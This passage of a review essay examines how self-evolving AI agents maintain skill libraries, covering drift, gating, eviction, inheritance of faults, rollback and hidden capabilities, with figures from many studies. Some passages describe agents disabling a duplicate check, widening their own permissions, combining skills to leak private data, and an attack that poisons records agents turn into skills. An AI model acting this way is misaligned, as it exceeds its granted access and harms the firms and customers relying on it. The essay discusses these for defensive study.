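Better filtering can help without removing any skills. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that performs household tasks in a text simulation. The agent succeeded 71.9% of the time when it chose skills by similarity alone, and 89.1% when it also checked each skill's stated conditions. Adding a language model that rejected unsuitable skills raised the success rate to 95.3%. During training, that model confidently rejected 29.6% of the retrieved skills. With the date skill, the agent would check whether the file comes from London before following the day-first rule.

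### What the library-drift experiment tested

Zhang and colleagues built Ratchet, a system meant to prevent library drift. In each of 100 rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts 100 short Python problems, each of which it had failed at least once in five earlier tries. It learns from 60 of them and is tested on the other 40 to measure its progress. A router gives the model at most one skill for each problem. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model writes a new skill by following a guide called a meta-skill.

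Ratchet gives each skill s a contribution score based on the problems where the model used it:

ĉ(s) = (successes − failures) / trials

Ratchet retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. It also limits the library to 50 active skills, and evicts the one with the lowest score when a new skill would exceed that limit.

With these settings, the pass rate on the 40 test problems rose from 0.258 before the system had any skills to an average of 0.584 in the last ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues define the gain as the average pass rate in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten. They ran each version three times:

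| Version | Gain in pass rate | Test problems given a skill | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.328 | 73% | 50 |
| Skills written but never given to the model | +0.002 | 0% | 42 |
| Best search match used without a model checking it | +0.077 | 98% | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | +0.187 | 80% | 50 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 | 19% | 2 |
| Cap raised to 100 | +0.317 | 75% | 100 |

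The first two rows show that the skills produced the improvement, since the model did not improve when it never received them. All three default runs gained at least 0.30. This is strong evidence that a model can write skills that help it with this kind of problem.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation of library drift. They argue that libraries deteriorate when skills accumulate without limits, and that retiring skills and capping the library's size prevent this. But no version of the experiment removed the retirement rule or the cap. When they doubled the cap, the average gain hardly changed, although individual runs varied more, from +0.172 to +0.440. A library of 100 skills did not fall below the no-skill baseline, but the experiment cannot show what would happen with 1,000.

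In the only version with a negative result, the library shrank to two skills, which the router seldom used. This version retired a skill after as few as 20 trials if the skill's score was zero or lower, meaning that it had succeeded half the time or less. Under this rule, a skill with a true success rate of 60% has a 24% chance of being retired at its first check, compared with about 0.2% under the default rule. The result shows that retiring skills on too little evidence can destroy a library, but this version is the opposite of unlimited accumulation.

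The loss of 0.019 is also less than the value of one test problem, since each of the 40 is worth 0.025. The score fell slightly in all three runs, by 0.005, 0.027 and 0.025, so the average may reflect a real decline. But this decline is measured from early rounds, when the model could already have had some skills, while library drift is defined by comparison with having no skills.

The table also gives little evidence that retirement and the cap are the most important parts of the system. Removing the model that could decline a retrieved skill reduced the gain by 0.251. Removing the writing guide reduced it by only 0.141, although Zhang and colleagues call the guide the most valuable component. Two other versions, which turned off different safeguards against duplicates, gained slightly more than the default, at +0.374 and +0.363.

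The number of skills removed by the retirement rule is unclear. A default run ended with 89 retired skills. At 100 problems a round, with a skill in use on about 73% of them, the model used skills roughly 7,300 times. At most 73 skills could therefore have reached 100 trials, even if no surviving skill had ever been used. So at least 16 of the 89 must have been removed in another way, such as eviction under the cap. As described, eviction has no minimum number of trials, so a new skill that fails on its first use could be evicted before an older one with a long, mediocre record.

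### A score without a baseline

Ratchet's contribution score measures how often the model succeeds with a skill, without comparing that to how often it succeeds alone. A score of −0.10 means 45 successes in 100 trials. The model alone solved about 26% of these problems, so the rule would retire a skill that raised success to 44%. On easy problems, it would keep a skill that lowered success from 90% to 60%.

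A high threshold for keeping skills may have helped in this experiment, because it left room for skills that worked even better. It could also have removed useful skills for difficult problems. A fairer score would be the model's success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it on the same problems. Measuring this requires extra runs, but not a repeat of every task. Withholding skills from a random tenth of tasks could provide a baseline for each type of problem.

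This weakness also undermines a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the expected pass rate with skills cannot fall more than 0.35 below the pass rate without them:

expected pass rate ≥ p₀ − (τ + ε + Cδ)

Here p₀ is the pass rate without skills, τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10, and ε is an allowance of 0.20 for luck in the scores. C is the cap of 50 skills, and δ is the 1 in 1,000 chance that luck affects a skill's score by more than ε, so Cδ is 0.05. With p₀ at 0.258, the guaranteed minimum is −0.092. A pass rate can't be negative, so the guarantee rules out nothing in this experiment.

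On easier problems, where p₀ is higher than 0.35, the minimum would be positive, but the argument still has gaps. It treats the contribution score as a difference from the no-skill pass rate, but the formula does not measure that difference. The 0.20 allowance for luck is also too small, because it fits a score between 0 and 1. The contribution score runs from −1 to 1, so it needs an allowance of about 0.39. The retirement rule also cannot protect against a new skill until that skill has had 100 trials.

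### What eviction loses

A size cap forces a library to remove skills even when all of them are useful. Removing the least-used skill seems sensible if future tasks will resemble recent ones. When the work changes, this rule gradually deletes skills for the old work.

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory. The agents stored their skills in a bank of limited size, which evicted the least-used skills when it was full. As number theory skills entered the bank, agents used the geometry skills less, and the bank began to evict them. Agents based on GPT-4o mini scored lower on algebra as they moved on to the later topics.

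Yu and colleagues then tried to preserve older skills by merging related ones and protecting those that had been useful before. These are the scores after all three topics, in percent:

| Model and treatment of old skills | Algebra (learned first) | Geometry | Number theory (learned last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary eviction | 84.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 nano, protected | 85.9 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
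| GPT-4o mini, ordinary eviction | 82.6 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, protected | 84.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

Protecting skills from eviction recovered only 0.3 to 2.6 points. With both models, the largest gain was in number theory, the newest topic, whose skills had the least time to fall out of use. Better organisation of the bank may therefore explain more of the improvement than keeping old skills does. The models could also solve many of these problems without any skill, which limits how much eviction can lower their scores. Evicting skills from a library of company-specific procedures would do more harm, because a model cannot work out a firm's unwritten rules from its training.

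A rule that retires skills based on recent use can delete ones that are needed rarely but regularly. Agents may use a firm's year-end accounting skill for one week and ignore it for the other 51, so the rule would probably delete it before the next year-end. Counting how often agents choose the skill when a year-end task arrives would give a better measure of its value. The library could also move idle skills to an archive that agents search only when the active skills don't fit. Archived skills take up little storage and don't crowd the ordinary search results.

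### Maintenance from usage logs

SkillOps, Skill-V and Selm are all methods for maintaining a skill library, but they rely on different evidence. SkillOps uses the fewest resources. It treats each skill like a software component with stated inputs, outputs and checks, and applies fixed rules to find faults. It uses records of success and failure to find skills that seldom work, and it also looks for identical code, missing checks, and skills whose outputs do not fit the next skill's inputs. Depending on the fault, it can merge, repair or retire a skill, add a check, or insert a converter between two skills.

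SkillOps has a more cautious retirement rule than the one Yu and colleagues tested. It retires a little-used skill only if the library also holds a duplicate, so it would keep the year-end accounting skill. A full pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and makes almost no calls to a language model.

Song and colleagues used SkillOps to clean a 200-skill library, then gave it to seven existing agents without changing the agents. The agents' success rates on household tasks rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. SkillOps also has its own planning agent, which succeeded on 79.5% of tasks with library maintenance and 71.9% without it. Removing the planner reduced success to 15.7%, so most of the agent's performance came from how it combined skills during a task.

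The paper also reports that SkillOps led the next-best agent by about 31 points with a library of 2,000 skills, but SkillOps appears to have been given details, such as which object to pick up, that the other agents had to work out. In a fairer test with 200 skills, where every agent received those details, SkillOps led by 8.9 points.

Fixed rules cannot detect when two skills do the same job in different words or code. This would prevent a harmful merger of the London and New York date skills, but also leave many real duplicates in place. The tests use one set of simulated household tasks, and the larger libraries consist mostly of skills that Song and colleagues damaged on purpose. Faults in a real library may be harder to detect with fixed rules.

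### Maintenance from disagreements

Skill-V looks for conflicts between a skill's checklist and the result of the task. Each skill can have a checklist of observable signs that an agent has followed it correctly. The checklist may be too lenient if the agent satisfies it but fails the task, or too strict if the agent doesn't satisfy it but succeeds. In either case, a language model is prompted to propose a revision.

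For the date skill, the checklist might require matching row counts. If the New York import passes that check but someone then reports that the dates are wrong, the report would justify Skill-V adding a check of the date order. A count of failures would show only that something had gone wrong.

Skill-V accepts a revised checklist only if it predicts success and failure on stored runs at least as well as the old one. This test rejected many plausible changes. Without it, the system accepted 46 revisions and succeeded on 75.0% of household tasks. A retrospective check found that only 27 of those revisions would have passed. With the test, the system accepted ten revisions and succeeded on 95.3% of tasks.

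Ma and colleagues also compared ways of maintaining the library. An unchanging library had a 73.4% success rate, one that only added skills had 68.8%, and one that added skills but revised them only after failures had 67.2%. The complete method reached 95.3%. Successes are therefore useful evidence too, because they can reveal instructions that are too strict.

These differences overstate the effect of the library, since the model was learning at the same time. When Ma and colleagues kept the fully trained model fixed, it succeeded 78.6% of the time without skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the revised one. Revising and adding skills therefore raised that model's success rate by 6.3 percentage points. Much of the remaining gap between the versions probably came from differences in how their models trained.

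Skill-V makes new skills available before anyone has tested them, and its description gives no rule for retiring old ones. The test on stored runs checks whether a revised checklist predicts past results, but it doesn't rerun the task with revised instructions. When an agent uses several skills in one task, the result can't show which one caused a failure.

### Maintenance from held-out tests

Selm tests a proposed version of the whole library on tasks that it did not use to write the changes, and accepts the new version only if the score improves. Because this tests the skills together, it can catch a skill that works alone but interferes with others.

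The gate had a large effect when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy was 56.5% with the full system, 42.5% without the gate, and 44.3% with no skills. If the small gap between the last two results is real, it is a clearer case of library drift than any in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because unvetted changes left the agent worse off than it was with no library. Accuracy also fell below the no-skill baseline, to 42.7%, when Selm ran without its slower reviews across many tasks and the general lessons they produce.

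Two further scores guide decisions about individual skills. A language model votes a skill up or down after reading records of its use, which changes its confidence score. A utility score, u, tracks the average reward, r̄, on recent tasks for which the agent received the skill:

new u = 0.6 × old u + 0.4 × r̄

Under this rule, the latest five updates account for 92% of the score, which helps Selm detect stale skills but makes the score noisy when each update covers few tasks. Selm retires a skill when its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence reaches zero. The utility threshold is so low that it removes only skills that almost always fail, so Selm has to rely on the votes to identify most of the merely unhelpful ones.

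The agent can receive up to three skills for a task, and each skill gets the same reward. A poor skill that often appears beside two good ones will therefore get a high utility score, much as poor traits spread beside good ones in Mesoudi's simulations. The utility score makes up 60% of a skill's rank in later searches, so an undeserved early success can lead agents to use a skill more often.

Selm limits its active library to 30 skills and blocks the names of retired ones so that they can't return. Accuracy fell to 50.4% without this block, which suggests that agents recreate failed skills. But the block applies only to exact names, so if Selm retires "import-dated-spreadsheet", a model can add the same instructions again as "load-spreadsheet-dates".

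Performance also depends on which model makes these decisions. *Selm* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, earned 20.5% of the available credit on the *SkillsBench* tasks when it maintained its own library and 31.3% when Claude Opus 4.6 maintained the library for it. A population of agents running small models could therefore benefit from one strong curator, although every agent would then inherit that curator's mistakes.

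SkillOps, Skill-V and Selm all depend on knowing whether a task succeeded. The London date skill's only check is its row count, so each New York file it misreads counts as a success. More trials would make its score more precise but no more accurate, and the skill would rise in the rankings.

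## How a faulty skill shapes the skills written after it

A faulty skill that ranks highly can also affect skills on other subjects. Suppose an agent at the London firm loads the date skill to import some invoices, and the user then asks it to write a skill for chasing late payments. The agent has just read that the day comes first, so it writes the same rule for due dates into the new skill, without mentioning the date skill. If someone later corrects the date skill, the payment skill will still treat 04/03/2026 as 4 March, and a New York customer whose invoice is due on April 3 will get a reminder a month early.

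The fault passed from the date skill to the payment skill through the agent's context, the text a model can read while it works. The payment skill is therefore a descendant of the date skill, although nobody copied or revised a file. Models of cultural evolution are poorly suited to representing this kind of inheritance. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, a new trait has at most two parents, but an agent with 100 skills in its context could draw on any of them when it writes a new one.

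The clearest evidence that a faulty skill shapes later ones comes from a puzzle experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which a model wrote better lessons when it did not have access to its earlier ones.

A fault can also pass through the records of an agent's work. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the log records them, and a model later distils a new rule from the log. The error can therefore return even after someone deletes the old rule. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier form of the loop, in which agents imitate flawed records of past runs and store the results as new records.

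Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared agents that stored the guidance they distilled with agents that used it for one task and then discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest difference came from Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% without stored guidance and 26.7% with it. Bad guidance leading to more bad guidance may not explain the whole difference, because bad guidance also does harm when an agent reloads it. Suspect rules did tend to follow earlier suspect rules, but the researchers present this as an association.

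### The update rule and three levels of contamination

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, express inheritance through context as a rule for updating a library:

M_r = M_(r−1) ∪ G(S_r), where S_r ~ π(· | M_(r−1))

M_r is the library after round r, and S_r is the set of skills the model writes in that round. G is the admission gate, which admits every skill if the system has no checks. π is the process of distilling skills, and the vertical bar means its output depends on the library the agent already had.

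In Shang and colleagues' experiment, an ungated library grew from 35 skills after the first round to 179 after the fifth. If one of the first 35 had a fault with a 5% chance of passing to each later skill, about seven of the 144 later skills would have it. Deleting the original skill would leave those seven in the library.

To define harm, they compare success on a task τ with and without a set of added skills, A:

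g(A, τ) = R(M ∪ A, τ) − R(M, τ)

Here R is the agent's success with a given library. They then distinguish three levels of contamination:

- Individual contamination occurs when adding a single skill lowers success.
- Combinatorial contamination occurs when two skills do no harm separately but lower success together. One skill might convert every incoming date to month/day/year, while the London skill reads the day first. Either works alone on a London file, but using one after the other swaps the day and month.
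- Systemic contamination occurs when the success of the whole library rises to a peak at some size, k*, and then falls as more skills arrive.

Systemic contamination is a pattern in the results, and the other two levels are possible causes. A library could also show this pattern because agents struggle to use many skills at once, even if no skill had passed a fault to another.

### Five rounds with and without a gate

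Shang and colleagues looked for this pattern using Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks that an agent carries out on a real command line and a program checks. They used 50 tasks to produce skills, kept 14 for the gate and reserved 25 for a final test. In each of five rounds, an agent built on the model Hy3 attempted each of the 50 tasks three times, with every active skill in its prompt, and then wrote new skills from the records. With only three general skills written by people, the agent succeeded 46% of the time.

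| Round | Success without a gate | Skills | Success with the gate | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated agent lost most of its early gains, while the gated one improved in every round with a library about a fifth of the size. On the 17 tasks rated hard, the ungated agent's success rate peaked at 53% in round 2 and fell to 35% in round 5, compared with 59% for the gated agent.

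The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the gate. The drop from 62% to 50% is equivalent to six tasks out of 50, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues reply that the shapes of the two curves could not arise by chance. But if five scores differed only by chance, 14 of their 120 possible orders, or about 12%, would rise to a peak and then fall. Only one order rises every time, so the gated agent's steady improvement is much harder to attribute to chance. Each curve also comes from a single sequence of rounds, so one unlucky batch of skills could have affected every later round.

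Crowding could also explain the fall. By round 5, the ungated agent had 179 skills in its prompt for every task, most of them irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues saw no such fall with a library of 100 skills, but their router gave the model at most one skill per problem. Testing 37 skills drawn at random from the ungated library would help separate crowding from contamination. If the random 37 did nearly as well as the gated 37, the gate's main benefit would be keeping the library small.

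The results are also more modest on the 25 reserved tasks, which were not used to produce the skills. The gated library raised Hy3's success rate on them from 32% to 44%, or from 8 tasks to 11. Four other models gained 8 to 16 percentage points with the same library, which suggests that its advice isn't specific to Hy3. However, Shang and colleagues report no score for the ungated library on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the gate helped.

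Shang and colleagues also tested both libraries on 200 short tasks that each ask for a single shell command. Success was 57.5% with the three hand-written skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The ungated library, though supposedly contaminated, still gained 8 points over the hand-written skills and trailed the gated library by only seven tasks. They suggest that contamination mainly hurts performance on long tasks, where one bad step can spoil the rest.

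Independent results vary by model. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also followed agents for ten rounds as they kept both their records and the rules distilled from them. With Llama-4-Scout, success on simulated science tasks declined in later rounds and ended at 7.2%, below the 9.4% reached without memory. With Gemma-4-31B, the same design finished at 56.3%, compared with 44.2% without memory, and beat all seven alternatives. Accumulation therefore doesn't have to end in decline, and a stronger model may cope better with imperfect rules.

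### What the gate checks

The gate, which Shang and colleagues call Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, sorts skills into three tiers. New skills start in the Cold tier, where the agent can't see them. A skill moves to the Warm tier if it passes three checks:

1. A program confirms that the file has the required fields in the right format.
2. The agent attempts the 14 gate tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall.
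3. A language model reads the skill and looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with the rest of the library.

A second stage looks for skills that work well together. Starting from an empty set, the system keeps adding the Warm skill that most improves success on the 14 tasks until no remaining skill helps. The chosen skills form the Hot tier, the only one that enters the agent's prompt. A rejected skill therefore can't mislead the agent or influence the skills it writes next.

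Removing one part of the gate at a time gave these results after five rounds:

| Version | Success | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay on the 14 tasks | 62% | 45 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that each check catches a largely different set of harmful skills. The table supports this only indirectly, because it shows the effect of each check but not which skills it rejected. The losses are also small, between one and five tasks out of 50. Still, the two checks that measure behaviour mattered more than the two that examine the text, which makes sense because a well-written file can still contain a fault. Every partial gate also matched or beat the ungated library's best round.

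Fourteen tasks are too few to detect small harms. Suppose the agent runs each task three times, succeeds about half the time, and the runs are independent. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 11 points from chance alone. A skill that lowers success by 5 points would pass the replay check about 36% of the time, compared with only 54% for a skill with no effect. The check is much better at catching large harms, and a skill that lowered success by 30 points would almost never pass.

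More tasks would help, but running them takes many tokens. Shang and colleagues count the replay among the checks that need no calls to a language model, because a program grades the results. However, the agent doing the tasks is a language model, and it used up to 0.94 million tokens per attempt. Running the 14 tasks once for a single candidate would take about 12 million tokens.

### Skills that fail in combination

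Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how precise a gate needs to be. They audited MemSkill, an agent whose skills decide what to store in its memory. Its gate accepts a new skill if the agent's overall score rises. Some accepted changes raised the score by as little as 0.6 points. But an audit with 314 questions, each answered with and without a skill, could measure that skill's contribution only to within about 4 points. If tasks were as noisy as these questions, an audit with 14 tasks would be accurate only to within about 19 points.

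The audit also found that a skill's value depends on the rest of the library. A skill for inserting new facts added 8.4 points when the library was complete, but only 1.8 after the researchers removed a skill that records how facts relate. Testing either skill alone would have missed most of this effect.

Over three runs, MemSkill's gate accepted 6 of 12 late candidates. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the final libraries with earlier versions that lacked those additions. The final libraries scored 1.4 points lower on average. Scores fell by 3.5 and 3.1 points on two benchmarks and rose by 2.5 on the third, but none of these changes is large compared with the audit's margin of error.

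Their alternative gate removes random groups of skills and calculates the loss per skill:

Δ_S(B) = [V(B) − V(B without S)] / |S|

V is the agent's score, B is the library, and |S| is the number of skills in the group. The decision takes into account both the average over several groups and the overall score. This gate accepted only 1 of the 12 candidates. Agents that used it scored an average of 1.4 points higher on questions about long conversations and 2.6 points higher on household tasks. These gains support testing skills in groups, but they are small.

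A much clearer case comes from *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent modelled on Voyager wrote skills for Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to line up five stones. One skill built attacks, and a script decided which skill to consult first. The script looked for the opponent's winning moves before the agent's own, which is sensible when only the opponent is about to win. Against a program that looks two moves ahead, the attacking skill kept producing positions in which either side could win on its next turn. The script then blocked one threat instead of winning, and the opponent won with another.

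The agent lost all 20 games this way. When Ban and colleagues removed the attacking skill, the agent won all 20. The 20 losses followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are far fewer than 20 independent tests, but the record of each decision leaves little doubt about the cause. Checking for the agent's own winning move first would also have fixed the problem, without removing any skill.

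When Ban and colleagues tested the agent on 1,756 fixed positions, removing the attacking skill led it to choose a good move in 274 positions where it had previously chosen a bad one, and it got worse in only five. This complicates their description of each component as sound on its own. A gate that compared the library with and without this skill could have caught the problem before a game began, provided the script was already in place. Some bad combinations show up as soon as the second member is added, so a gate need not test every group.

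### What remains after deleting the source

Shang and colleagues tested whether faults pass to later skills, which neither the memory audit nor the board game did. They returned to their ungated library after round 5, identified eight harmful skills and removed them. In a second version, they also removed the skills descended from those eight. They call this version an oracle because it requires a record of descent that most libraries don't keep.

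Shang and colleagues report in their detailed figures that success had fallen by 12.3 points since round 3. Removing the eight source skills recovered 1.7 points, and removing their descendants as well raised the total recovered to 6.7, leaving 5.6 points unrecovered. They conclude that contamination is structurally irreversible and that a library must stop bad skills before agents can load them.

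The difference between the two treatments is what inheritance through context predicts, but it is small. Each of the 150 runs is worth about 0.7 points, so removing the sources gained two or three successful runs, and removing the descendants gained seven or eight more. The remaining loss is even harder to interpret. If the oracle removed every descendant, faults inherited from those eight skills can't explain it, but crowding or unidentified harmful skills could. The round-3 score may also have been lucky, since it was the highest of five.

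One lineage shows how a fault might survive the deletion of a skill. In round 3, the agent wrote a skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. In round 4, it wrote two more, on merging and rebasing, which both combine separate lines of work. Deleting the first skill left the other two in the library, and the agent then failed four of the seven Git tasks among the 25 tasks reserved for testing.

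The example shows that skills derived from a faulty skill can remain in the library after the faulty one is removed, but it doesn't show that they caused the failures. Four failures in seven tasks is a rate of 57%, and Hy3 failed 56% of all the reserved tasks even with the gated library. Attempting the same seven tasks without the two later skills would be a fairer test of their effect.

Skills can outlast the faulty material they came from, and this is easier to see when someone plants the fault deliberately, because they know what to look for. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called SkillJack, in which attackers planted harmful records that agents then turned into skills. Of the attacks that worked through those skills, 80% still worked after the planted records were deleted.

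### How much a full clean-up removes

Removing a whole lineage also discards good skills. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as all later skills whose authors had it in context. Without a gate, the agent had the entire library in context, so all 74 skills from rounds 4 and 5 count as descendants of the Git skill. Deleting them would remove useful work unrelated to Git and could lower success. A narrower definition would spare that work, but someone would have to judge which skills had inherited the fault.

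Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured the cost of the broad definition in a system for erasing private information. When a user asks an agent to forget a message, the system also erases every memory that the model wrote with that message in view. This is the safe choice, because anything the message could have influenced is among the erased memories. If a memory has f sources and the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability close to

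(1 − p)^f

Forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. Reading four messages at a time also led to better answers.

The same formula applies to skills if faults are scattered at random. Suppose 1% of a library is faulty. An agent that reads 100 skills while writing a new one has a 63% chance of reading at least one faulty skill, compared with 5% for an agent that reads five. Reading fewer skills limits the spread of a fault and the amount of work to discard later. Agents that follow the Agent Skills format read only the names and descriptions of most skills, so they may inherit fewer faults than the agents in Shang and colleagues' experiment, which had every skill in the prompt.

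### Going back to a saved library

A firm can reverse contamination by restoring an old version of its whole library, as long as somebody has kept a clean copy. If Shang and colleagues had reloaded their round-3 library, the agent would have returned to the state that scored 62%, but it would have lost everything it learned in rounds 4 and 5. Removing the fault while keeping the later improvements is harder.

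In *VisualEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent that answers questions about images revises its skill library over 16 rounds. After each round, the system saves the new library and tests it on the same 200 examples. The next round starts from the saved library with the best score, which may be several rounds old. With the model Qwen3.5-Plus, this method averaged 77.6% accuracy on separate test questions, compared with 72.2% for always continuing from the latest library and 68.8% for the original library. The comparison used only one model, but it suggests that regularly returning to earlier versions can improve the final library.

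Restoring the highest-scoring copy works only if the score identifies the right one. Ban and colleagues also studied an agent that repeatedly rewrote its own Gomoku program and judged each version by a combined score. The version with the highest score, 357.8, won 9 of 20 games against the strongest opponent. An ancestor that scored 347.0 had won 19, and the original program had won all 20. The score had risen partly because longer games earned credit.

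A fault that doesn't lower the score can go undetected, so every library the firm has saved since an agent wrote the date skill may contain it. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the older the last clean copy is, and the more learning the firm loses by restoring that copy.

### Repairing only what the fault touched

Selective repair aims to remove a fault without restoring an earlier version of the library, and few agent systems support anything like it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

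Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what six existing memory systems do when a source is deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a changed tool. Depending on the system and the change, 70% to 94% of the affected items stayed in use. Their own method withdraws every item derived from the source, rebuilds those worth saving from sound material, and returns an item to use only if it passes a check. If the record of which items came from which is complete, no invalid item stays in use. But on tool-use tasks, the method restored only 45% of the items it could try to rebuild after a correction and 22% after a deletion.

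*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces what depended on a faulty memory, keeps any of it that also has a trusted source, and redoes only the work that affects the final answer. The system corrected the answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 40.7% when the agent cleared its entire memory, and it preserved all the sound memories.

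These results are weaker evidence about faulty descendants than they seem. Of 143 memories derived from affected material, 141 had another trusted source, so only two showed how the system handles a memory without one. The test for support is also lenient, because a single trusted source is enough even if it backs up only part of a memory. Under that rule, the payment skill might stay in use because a sound source supported its reminder schedule, even though its date order came from the faulty skill.

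The same mistake also came back in 26.6% of the corrected cases when the agent faced the request again with its repaired memory. Redoing nearly all the original work cut this to 7.1% but raised the number of model calls per case from 5.7 to 24. A firm could reserve the more thorough repair for skills that handle payments and accept the lighter one for skills that format reports.

Keeping the original text can make a repair simpler. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models each rewrite expert skills 30 times without testing the results. Pass rates on the *SkillsBench* tasks fell by 14.6 points on average. The lost details were mostly ones that the models would not have written unprompted, and restoring them recovered most of the drop. The researchers could restore them because they could compare the rewrites with the experts'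 originals. The payment skill has no correct earlier version, since it contained the wrong date order from the start. To repair it, someone must first discover that the agent was reading the date skill when it wrote the payment skill.

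## Abilities that nobody approved

Even when every skill in a library works as its author intended, the library can let an agent do things that no reviewer had in mind. A hidden capability is anything an agent can do with its library that no review of a single skill considered. In set notation, it is any member of

H(L) = A(L) − [R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)]

A(L) is everything the agent can do with library L, and R(s) is everything the reviewer of skill s considered. Hidden capabilities can be harmless or even useful. An agent may also have had a hidden capability before it loaded any skills, so showing that the library caused it requires a comparison with an agent that has no skills loaded.

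Hidden capabilities have three main sources, which could all occur at the London firm:

- Skills combine. One skill reads customers' bank details from private files to prepare refunds, and another posts sales figures on the firm's public website. An agent with both can publish the bank details.
- Revisions widen a skill's permissions. The date skill starts with permission to add rows to one table. After a failed import, an agent revises it to write to any table, and a later revision lets it delete duplicates. It can now delete any record in the database.
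- Agents save unsafe shortcuts that succeeded. The database rejects a file because some invoice numbers appear twice, so the agent switches off the duplicate check. The rows load, the row count matches, and the agent saves the step. Later imports can lead the firm to pay a supplier twice.

A careful reviewer could find the wider permissions or the shortcut by reading the current version of the date skill. But neither skill in the first example mentions publishing bank details, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time cannot see the danger.

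### More combinations than anyone can review

A library of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Shang and colleagues' gated library has 37 skills, which make 666 pairs, while their ungated library has 179, which make 15,931 pairs and about 940,000 triples. A reviewer spending one minute on each would need 33 working days for the ungated library's pairs and almost eight years for its triples. Adding one more skill would create 179 new pairs. Tests for combinations that lower task success could also miss dangerous ones, because an agent can publish bank details and still finish its task.

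Most pairs of skills are harmless. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how many are not, using 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub. A scanner labelled each skill with up to eight permissions, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. The researchers listed ten forbidden combinations of permissions, such as reading files together with sending data out. Individually, 651 skills contained none of these combinations, but the scanner flagged 47,075 (22%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

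The scanner raises many false alarms, partly because it reacts to words in a skill's description as well as to code. The researchers audited 200 flagged cases and estimated that 18% of the flags were genuine (95% confidence interval: 11% to 27%). That implies roughly 4% of the pairs are risky, or about 8,600 pairs that a review of single skills would have passed.

A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily give an agent a new ability. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, changing only the skills in the prompt. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with a pair that supplied the necessary permissions, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. The models' willingness to obey mattered more than the skills did. An agent with an unrestricted command line can download and run programs without any skill, so removing the pair would not take that ability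 away.

### Limits on permissions and data

An overseer can rule out many combinations without testing them by limiting what the agent can do in total. Let P(s) be the permissions of one skill. The whole library then has

P(L) = P(s₁) ∪ P(s₂) ∪ … ∪ P(sₙ)

No combination of skills can have a permission that is missing from P(L). If nothing in a library of 179 skills can send data out of the firm, no combination of them can publish bank details. Checking this takes 179 look-ups, and Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond per installation. The guarantee holds only if the software enforces the permissions and the agent cannot bypass them.

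The skills in a large library will usually have every permission between them. The scanner found that 70.5% of the ClawHub skills could send data over the network and 45.6% could read files. Limiting the permissions in each session is therefore more practical than limiting them across the library. When an agent loads the skill that reads bank details, the software can withhold permission to post on the web until the session ends.

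Limits on data flow are more selective. The software marks the bank details as private when the agent reads them and blocks marked data from reaching the website. The agent can still post sales figures it got elsewhere. Language models make this harder, because any sentence a model writes after reading a private file might contain information from that file. A cautious system has to mark everything the model writes afterwards, which also blocks harmless work unless somebody approves exceptions.

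Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, object that sandboxes and lists of allowed actions cannot stop permitted tools from forming a dangerous chain. The objection holds for limits on individual tools, but a limit on the whole session also covers the chain. Their warning about saved data is harder to answer. If an agent writes a customer's details or a password into a skill, a later session can load that text without its privacy label, unless the library stores the label with the skill.

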